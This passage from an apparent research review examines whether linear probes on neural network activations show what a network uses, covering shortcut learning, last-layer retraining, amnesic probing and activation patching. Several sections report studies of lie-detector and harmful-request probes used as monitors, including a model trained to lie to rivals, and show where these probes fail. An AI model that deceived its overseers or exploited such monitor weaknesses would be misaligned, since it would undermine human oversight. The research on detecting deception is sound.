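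Task and time step together might still predict value, so the researchers compared pairs of frames that matched on both. The main π0.5 probe gave the higher-value frame the higher score in 94% of 4,605 pairs, which is good evidence that it does not rely only on task and time. The researchers also report about 50% after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, but any probe would score about 50% on that test.

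Other results suggest that the probe was not a general measure of success. On another benchmark, RobotWin, R² for a π0.5 probe fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to −0.85 on new ones. When the researchers replaced the instruction but kept the image in LIBERO-Goal, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. If the probe had measured progress towards the requested task, it would probably have scored the original higher far more often.

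Zhang, Nie and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 16 short action sequences proposed by π0.5. Success at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% for a random choice among the 16. The gain can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the selection program also tried each sequence in a simulator and took the reward into account. The gain also doesn't show that π0.5 uses the decoded information when acting alone, because here the outside program used it.

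### Deciding whether to speak

A baseline on the raw input made a large difference in *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026). The study gave Qwen3-8B conversations between several people, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing to speak or stay silent. Silence was the right choice about 87% of the time, so a probe that always predicted silence could look accurate. Mendi and Bent therefore used AUROC instead of accuracy.

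A probe can score above chance without showing that a model has already made a decision. In one test of whether a model had decided before it began to reason, a probe on its activations at that point scored 0.664, while a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The text alone therefore accounts for about four fifths of the probe's margin over chance, and the remaining difference is within the uncertainty of the two scores.

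Mendi and Bent designed their test to avoid inflating the 0.664 score. Examples that called for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of those that called for silence came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could have scored well by telling the two sources apart. To prevent this, they tested within one kind of scenario at a time. They also chose the layer without using the test data, since picking the best of many layers on that data inflates the score.

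A shuffled-label control also showed that nominal chance was too low a baseline for a probe that predicted which of five kinds of contribution a conversation needed. Guessing would score 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The real probe scored 0.506, still well above the control.

The probe score for the decision to speak stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 after the reasoning ended, which suggests that the decision forms late. But by then the model has written out its reasons, so the probe may only be recovering what the text contains. The probes also transferred poorly. One trained on short reconstructed contexts performed near chance on full conversations. New probes on the full conversations did find a modest signal beyond the text before the reasoning began.

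### Information that the task does not need

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network needs what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) gave the classic demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was constant, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using new sentences in both past and present.

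A probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on one of the networks trained on pairs in which tense did not vary, and 82.9% accurate on the same architecture trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject and object were singular or plural gave similar results. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it still made little difference whether tense had varied in training.

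They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in a random half of the strings, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information and solved the task just as well, so larger networks may keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

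The same difficulty arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers could decode the category of an object people saw from broad parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

### A probe can learn the shortcut too

A probe is a trained model, so a spurious correlation in its training data can mislead it, just as it can a policy. Suppose a layer of the left/right robot has only two activations, h = (T, Z). T is +1 for the instruction "right" and −1 for "left", and Z is +1 for a white background and −1 for a brown one. Researchers fit a probe for the instruction, w₁T + w₂Z, on the original training episodes, where T = Z.

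The output on those episodes is (w₁ + w₂)T, which is exactly right whenever the two weights add up to 1. The data can't decide between these solutions, so the penalty on large weights does. The sum w₁² + w₂² is smallest when both weights are 0.5, and the probe becomes

0.5T + 0.5Z.

The probe is perfectly accurate on held-out episodes with the usual pairing. In every crossed episode, Z = −T, so the probe outputs 0 and can't distinguish "left" from "right", even though one of its two inputs is the instruction.

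If the background produces larger activations than the instruction, the probe does worse than chance. With h = (T, 5Z), the smallest weights that fit the data are 1/26 and 5/26, and the output is (T + 25Z) / 26. On crossed episodes this is about −0.92T, so the probe predicts the wrong instruction every time.

The opposite mistake is possible too. If the network had discarded the instruction and kept only the background, a probe for the instruction would still score 100% on the usual pairing.

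The remedy is to train and score the probe on episodes from all four cells. T and Z are then uncorrelated, and the best weights are 1 for the instruction and 0 for the background. If the instruction is missing from the activations, accuracy falls to 50%. Nobody has to retrain the policy for this, only run it on the new combinations. (Refitting the policy's own last layer on such data is a way to change its behaviour.)

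*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same reversal in a real language model. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could have learned either one.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied in every evaluated rival trial. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first result alone could easily be misread as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the broken correlation may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may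 have recovered a copy of the input rather than anything like a belief.

A probe can learn either of the two properties, and which one it learns can be as arbitrary as the maze agents' choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Jayabahu compared two probes on one version of the prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted on that version and the other carried over from a different version. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

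### Probes for lies and harmful requests

Developers hope to use probes as monitors that need little compute and flag lies or dangerous requests, but probes can fail on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. *Position* (2026) tested deception probes on honest texts that resembled deception on the surface, such as harmless sarcasm, and the probes often flagged them as deceptive.

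von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the correlations behind such failures. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another, whose training data had always paired true and false answers to the same prompt, barely changed (0.906 to 0.901).

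A second test checked whether the probes detect truth or compliance with instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores two answers, "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they had apparently learned to detect compliance. The remaining probe passed this test but got every pair wrong in another test, where a character held a false belief.

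Better training data helped a lot. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions demanded a false answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. It scored 1.000 on the compliance test, as one would expect, and 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The second score is stronger evidence because the probe had not trained on such characters. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise found that deception probes failed when the style changed but reached about 0.98 on unseen styles after training on more varied ones. The activations contained the information, and the earlier probes failed because their training data was too narrow.

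A probe's performance can depend heavily on the wording of its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They recommend separate probes for specific kinds of deception instead of one for all.

With probes, as with behavioural tests, researchers can only break the correlations they have thought of. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier lie detectors passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confounders almost perfectly. It still scored only 0.171 when the same character's prompt preceded both true and false answers, and the researchers have not identified what it was detecting.

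## Can a network hold the right information and still act on the shortcut?

It can, as a policy with two weights shows. Suppose two versions of the left/right robot compute the same last-layer activations, h = (T, Z). As before, T is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and Z is +1 for white and −1 for brown. Each robot goes right if a weighted sum of T and Z is positive and left if it is negative, and the robots differ only in their weights.

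| Instruction and background | Policy A: 0.2T + 0.8Z | Policy B: 0.8T + 0.2Z |
|---|---|---|
| "Right", white (matched) | 1, goes right | 1, goes right |
| "Left", brown (matched) | −1, goes left | −1, goes left |
| "Right", brown (crossed) | −0.6, goes left | 0.6, goes right |
| "Left", white (crossed) | 0.6, goes right | −0.6, goes left |

Both policies get every training input right and produce identical sums on those inputs, so their training loss is the same. A is right on 0% of crossed inputs and B on 100%.

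A probe fitted on all four cells again puts all its weight on T, so it decodes the instruction from either robot with 100% accuracy. The robots differ only in the weights that turn h into an action, and the probe doesn't take those weights as input. A larger probe or a better control task wouldn't distinguish the robots either, because h would still be the same for both.

More training on matched episodes wouldn't turn A into B either. T equals Z in every such episode, so each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at 0.6.

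### Birds on the wrong background

Image classifiers are the clearest real example, because their last layer is usually a weighted sum like the robots'. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, so the bird is the intended feature and the background is the cue. Bird and background match in two groups of 3,498 and 1,057 training images and conflict in two groups of 184 and 56, so the cue is right for 95% of the training images.

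The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned separate copies on several versions of the data. They tested each copy on birds with backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
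| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. Its score of 38.4% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was often following the background. Yet when the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

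Policy A would also follow the instruction every time if a grey wall made Z zero, because its sum would then be 0.2T. Removing a cue is a weak way to look for a shortcut, but here it shows that the network's own last layer could use the information about the bird when nothing outweighed it.

The last row shows that a loss isn't always due to a shortcut. That network had no chance to learn the cue, but it still lost about 20 points when backgrounds appeared, presumably because they were unfamiliar. The network in the first row is a fairer comparison for the middle two because it also trained with backgrounds.

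Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a class on the full image was roughly the sum of its scores on the bird alone and on the background alone. The weighted sum in the robot example is therefore a fair approximation of how this network combines the two features.

Birds could also act as the shortcut, so the network wasn't simply drawn to backgrounds. The researchers reversed the task, making the network classify the background with the bird as the cue. A network trained on images where bird and background always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1%, but it reached 92.7% with the birds removed.

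### Networks that score zero

In the experiment with cars and trucks described earlier, the networks' predictions depended entirely on a handwritten digit in the top half of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues used these "Dominoes" images to test whether the networks had represented the bottom half at all. The top half was always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, was a car or truck, a coat or dress, or a handwritten 7 or 9.

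When the digit in the top half of the image always matched the label in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a linear probe on the last convolutional layer, fitted to data in which the two halves varied independently, recovered 7s and 9s in the bottom half with 99% worst-group accuracy. The probe also did well on clothing but poorly on cars and trucks, which became decodable once the digit was wrong in 1% of training images. Blacking out the digit would not have settled what the networks encoded about the bottom half, because a black rectangle looks more like a 1 than a 0 and could still sway the prediction.

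A further control weakens the results under perfect correlation. The researchers trained networks on the top digit alone, then probed them for the bottom half, which they had not seen in training. The probes reached 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, probes on the networks trained on whole images did about as well. Features that separate a 0 from a 1 apparently also separate a coat from a dress, so the networks trained on whole images may have learned nothing about clothing. Only the result for 7s and 9s clearly shows learning under a perfect correlation. When the digit was right 99% or 95% of the time, the networks trained on whole images beat the control on all three kinds of image.

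### Replacing the last layer

These probes have the same form as a classifier's last layer, so researchers can replace that layer with a probe. In last-layer retraining, they train the network as usual, discard its last layer, freeze the rest, and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues did this with about 500 images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the cue, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about four points on both datasets, because the cue had raised accuracy on the common groups.

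The method also provides a real counterpart to policies A and B, in networks that behaved very differently while holding nearly the same decodable information about the bird. The researchers trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After last-layer retraining, it ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%, and the network that had scored 24.1% scored 88.0%.

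In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found the same when they compared training methods. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, the figures were 90% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO had produced a much better policy without making the bird any easier to decode, so its advantage lay mostly in the weights of the last layer. A researcher who compared the original networks only by probing would have judged them equal.

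The decodable information needn't come from training on the task. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fitted only a last layer to Waterbirds, and got 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Using networks with no pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 6.9% to 53.9%, though on CelebA, which has far more images, they still raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that a network can hold information it doesn't act on. It is poor evidence that networks learn the intended feature despite a shortcut, and CelebA is better evidence for that claim.

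### When the intended feature is never learned

Last-layer retraining can work only if earlier layers represent the intended feature. A calculation in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) helps explain why even a few exceptions to the correlation matter so much.

Let p be the share of training examples in which the cue points to the correct label, and suppose the network has already learned the cue. The best it can do with the cue alone is to give the label it points to a probability of p. Its error is then 1 − p on the examples where the cue is right and p on those where it is wrong. Averaged over all examples, this comes to

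p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Before learning anything, a network would give each label a probability of ½, so its average error would be ½. The gradient for learning the intended feature is proportional to this error, so learning the cue multiplies that gradient by 4p(1 − p). This factor is 0.19 when p is 95%, about 0.04 when p is 99%, and zero when the correlation is perfect. The network then learns the intended feature slowly or not at all, which fits the results for cars and trucks.

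A network can still learn the intended feature from a weak gradient if training lasts long enough. In simulations with an endless supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues found that this eventually happened even at 99%. Different neurons learned the cue and the intended feature, and when the correlation was strong, the network still encoded the cue afterwards. Some robot policies also keep encoding a cue that they have stopped following. In the simulations, last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the weights on the cue's neurons, much like reducing A's 0.8 to zero. The researchers' analysis also suggests that in a small network the cue may occupy so many neurons that too few are left for the intended feature.

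LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a network can come to rely entirely on a cue. They analyse a two-layer network trained to predict whether two inputs are the same or different (the XOR function). A third input is the cue, which is correlated with the label, and the remaining inputs are noise. They assume that exceptions to the correlation become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong, even when there is enough data for the network to have learned XOR if the cue had been absent.

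The cue's weights start growing sooner because the cue is useful on its own, while each XOR input is useful only in combination with the other. Once the network is confident on the common examples, their gradients nearly vanish, and it sees too few exceptions to learn XOR. When exceptions were more frequent, simulated networks learned XOR, again in separate neurons and without losing the cue. Last-layer retraining assumes that networks learn both features, and LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption has lacked a theoretical justification.

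The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which features a network uses and how well probes can decode them. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, the usual choice for large models. Networks trained with Adam relied less on simple features, and probes on their representations distinguished cars from trucks more accurately. So whether the intended feature is decodable may change when the same architecture is trained with a different optimizer.

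### Beyond image classifiers

Other kinds of network can also encode the correct answer but give a wrong one, even when no known cue explains the error. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) tested small transformers on questions about objects in different positions, or slots, including a type of question left out of training. The correct answer could be decoded almost perfectly throughout, but one fully trained model answered from the wrong slot in up to 87% of the cases where the choice of slot affected the answer.

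*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examined networks that store pairs of items and must later recall one item when given the other. Thirteen networks that had failed to learn the task recalled the right item 3% to 14% of the time. A linear decoder recovered it from their memories 52.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% when the researchers looked it up under the wrong partner. In three networks that had learned the task, the decoder recovered the right item 88.4% of the time and the networks themselves recalled it 93.3% of the time, so a probe can also understate what a network can retrieve.

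The effect is smaller in large language models answering questions. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that a probe picked out the correct answer in 27.2% to 30.8% of the cases where the model failed, compared with 10.0% to 14.9% for a probe trained on random labels.

### Where the answer is lost

When a probe gives the right answer and the network gives the wrong one, it is tempting to conclude that the last layer discarded the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this doesn't follow. Let Y be the correct answer, R the network's final activations, S the scores that it computes from R for each possible answer, and Ŷ the answer with the highest score. Each of these depends only on the one before it, and a computation can't add information about Y. The remaining uncertainty about Y can therefore only grow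 or stay the same:

H(Y | R) ≤ H(Y | S) ≤ H(Y | Ŷ).

The first gap, H(Y | S) − H(Y | R), is the information about Y lost between the activations R and the scores S. Comparing a probe on R with the network's answer covers both gaps, so it can't show which one the loss occurred in.

Their counterexample is a model that always answers "class 0". Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Y, and the scores S for the two classes are 0 and Y − 2. The second score is −2 when Y is 0 and −1 when Y is 1, so the model's answer Ŷ is always 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on R gives the correct class on every error, but so does a decoder that reads the second score. The scores retain all the information about Y, since H(Y | R) and H(Y | S) are both zero, while H(Y | Ŷ) is one bit. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make the model perfect.

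Policy A has the same property. Its sum is different in each of the four cells (1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1), so anyone who knew the exact value could work out the instruction. The information is lost only when the robot reduces the sum to its sign.

To find out where a real model loses the answer, researchers can fit one decoder to the activations and another to the scores, then compare them on the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, added some distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one of the names. At the last checkpoint, a probe on one of the model's layers identified the right task in 225 of the 272 trials that the model got wrong. But in a separate test on new prompt wordings, the decoder fitted to the final activations did not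 do detectably better than the one fitted to the scores. This comparison had only about 20 training examples per task and could easily have missed a real loss, but the large gap between the probe and the model's answers is no evidence that the last layer discards the information.

### What a cheap repair is worth

If a probe can decode information that a network doesn't act on, a simple repair may work. For example, a policy C whose activations contain only Z would behave exactly like A in all four cells, so a crossed test couldn't distinguish them. A balanced probe could, because it would decode the instruction with 100% accuracy from A and 50% from C. New weights on the last layer would fix A, but C would need retraining from an earlier layer.

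Retraining only the last layer can save a lot of work. It needs group labels for only a small set of images, whereas Group DRO needs them for every training image, and fitting the new layer takes minutes. A similar correction is possible in language models without any retraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha shifted Pythia-1.4B's activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. At the last checkpoint this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random shift of the same size corrected 21. Accuracy over all trials, including those already correct, rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. At an early checkpoint the same method slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%.

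The repair depends on data in which the shortcut fails. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that the method helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the original training data. They controlled the balance of both sets and found that retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when the new set was better balanced than the original. Some earlier methods had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. For the left/right robot, the engineers would need episodes from the crossed cells, the same episodes they would need for a crossed test.

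Being able to decode a feature also doesn't guarantee that retraining the last layer will make the network rely on it much more. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with scrambled textures, to make it rely more on shape. On the shape-and-texture images described earlier, the network had originally followed shape in 21.4% of the choices that matched either shape or texture. Retraining the last layer raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the scrambled images raised it to 81.4%. The evidence also comes mostly from classifiers, which make one decision per input. A robot with a new last layer would move differently and soon see camera images that its old movements never produced, so activations recorded from the old policy may be a poor guide to how well the repair will work on the new images.

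Even if policy A can be repaired, it goes to the wrong mat in every crossed episode until someone changes its weights, no matter how easily a probe can read the instruction. Changing the weights produces a different policy, and the engineers have to run that policy in the crossed cells to find out where it goes.

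## Do interventions on the internals settle what is used?

Probing can't distinguish policies A and B, but changing an activation and letting the network finish its computation can. The table shows how such edits affect the two robots in a matched episode ("right" with a white background, where T and Z are both 1).

| Edit | Policy A: 0.2T + 0.8Z | Policy B: 0.8T + 0.2Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, goes right | 1, goes right |
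| Erase the instruction (T = 0) | 0.8, goes right | 0.2, goes right |
| Replace the instruction (T = −1) | 0.6, goes right | −0.6, goes left |
| Replace the background (Z = −1) | −0.6, goes left | 0.6, goes right |

Replacing the instruction changes B's choice of mat but not A's, so in these episodes B's choice uses the instruction and A's does not. This test doesn't need a crossed episode, because the edit creates the conflict inside the network. Erasing the instruction is less informative, because the background alone is enough to send B right. Erasure would work in a crossed episode, such as one with the instruction "right" and a brown background, where it changes B's sum from 0.6 to −0.2 and B goes left.

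In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which activations hold the instruction, or whether an edit changes anything else. They have developed several ways to choose what to change and what to replace it with.

### Removing a decoded property

Amnesic probing removes whatever lets a probe decode a property, then measures how much worse the network does its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's prediction of words. For a property with two values, they fit a linear probe with weights w and subtract the part of the activations that lies along w:

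h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

Since w · h′ is now zero, that probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still detect it along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the step until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

Any damage to the activations could make BERT perform worse, so the method has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the network and retrains its final layers, to see whether the missing property explains the drop in performance.

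A probe of BERT's representations identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when this property was removed, BERT's word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six grammatical properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although with only six properties they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

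The study's large effects are less secure than this null result. To remove a word's dependency label (its grammatical role, such as subject), INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions also reduced accuracy to 12%.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use, while disturbing the activations less than INLP does. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

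| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, the random control did more damage than the real removal for two of the three properties, but with the other methods it did almost none. BERT still seems to use all three properties, but the performance drop from removing the dependency label shrinks from 85 points to between 7 and 15. The true drop could be somewhat larger, because neither method guarantees removing information that only a nonlinear decoder could find.

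An edit can therefore fail by removing too little or by changing too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They call an edit complete if a separately trained probe then finds the intended new value, or no value if the edit was meant to remove the property. They call it selective if probes for other properties give the same results as before. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.) They edited whether a sentence's subject was represented as singular or plural, and checked whether this also changed the represented number of another noun nearby, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys".

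In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations to the opposite value instead of erasing the property, and it scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Three nonlinear replacement methods were also fairly complete, but their selectivity was only 0.37 to 0.40. These three did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers and worse in the last three, so no method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure is inherently flawed, because the subject of an English sentence can be singular or plural but can't lack number. If so, the low completeness scores may partly reflect probes that were not trained on such activations.

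### The maze network

Patching replaces activations with ones that the same network produced on another input, rather than erasing them. Researchers often call this resampling when the other input is a natural one chosen to share some property with the original.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied it to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a mouse that often goes to the upper right corner when the cheese is elsewhere. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

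If the 11 channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's location, then replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. The researchers tried this in 200 mazes, at the junction where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects it.

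A control with random channels makes the result look weaker. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. All these averages may be small because most squares offer little real choice. Even so, much of the effect of the 11 channels did not depend on where the cheese was.

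Mini and colleagues also redirected the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a large positive value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner.

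The mouse also often ignored cheese that was far from that route. When the researchers inserted activations from a maze with the cheese that far away, the mouse likewise went on towards the corner. The cheese's location is easy to find in this network, and the network demonstrably uses it, but the agent still misgeneralizes. Showing that a policy uses the intended feature therefore doesn't show that the policy will follow that feature when it conflicts with the cue.

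A follow-up analysis of the same network looked for where it comes to favor the corner over the cheese. In the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses a move, the analysis found channels that each correspond to a direction. When the total activation of the "up" channel was high, the mouse almost always went up. In those cases, up was also nearly always the way to the cheese if the cheese was in its training region, but when the cheese was elsewhere, the activation was often high because the path to the corner led up. Similarly, at junctions where a "right" channel's activation was high, the path to the right led to the corner about twice as often as to the cheese.

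Setting the "up" channel to zero raised the mouse's success from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But the mouse starts at the bottom left, so going up is seldom useful in these mazes, and any change that discouraged it might have helped. The experiment doesn't explain why the channel responds to the path to the corner.

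### Decodable in one layer, influential in another

In the maze network, the channels that visibly showed the cheese's location also affected its behavior. Other networks encode a property in one set of activations but depend on a different set for their answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer has a set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token from which it computes the answer.

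The researchers took an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed. They then patched the remaining shape's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although that shape was already in the one-shape image. Yet linear probes recovered the total count poorly from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the same tokens had no effect.

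The second half of this result is less surprising than the first, because a standard vision transformer ignores all tokens except CLS at the very end, so whatever the others hold by then cannot matter. The middle layers are more interesting, because a researcher who used only probes would have passed over them. With more shapes, patching one of these tokens moved the answer towards the other image's count but often not all the way, which fits the idea that each token holds only part of the information. The experiments cover one trained network and 20 pairs of images.

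Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar gap for something a language model has to infer. Llama-3.3-70B played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, which neither speaker stated. Just before the model's next turn, a probe could identify the other speaker's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but by layer 40 its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

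The researchers then took two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of them. They measured the effect as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is the confidence of a probe on the last layer that the speaker has the inserted level of expertise. E was 0.01 for edits at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

Those figures need care because p comes from a probe, not from what the model writes. E mostly measures whether an edit persists to the end of the network, and a late edit has fewer layers to pass through. The model's predictions are better evidence. Late edits changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while edits at layer 8 changed almost none. Even then, the information at layer 8 may be redundant rather than unused, because the conversation presumably still contained all the signs of the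 speaker's original level, and later layers could have used them again.

### Switching off features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active, which is zero for most features on any given input. Researchers hope that single features will be easier to interpret than single activations. They switch off a set of features by subtracting the corresponding terms fᵢdᵢ from h and running the rest of the network.

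*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct picks out the features that affect the model's answers. The model had to label factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers ranked 16,384 features in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

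Switching off features from both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements with 16 features and for up to 27% with 54. Sets of the same size from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits hadn't simply broken it. The features from the probe's list alone affected the probe's output more than the model's answer, as expected if they matter mainly to the probe. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

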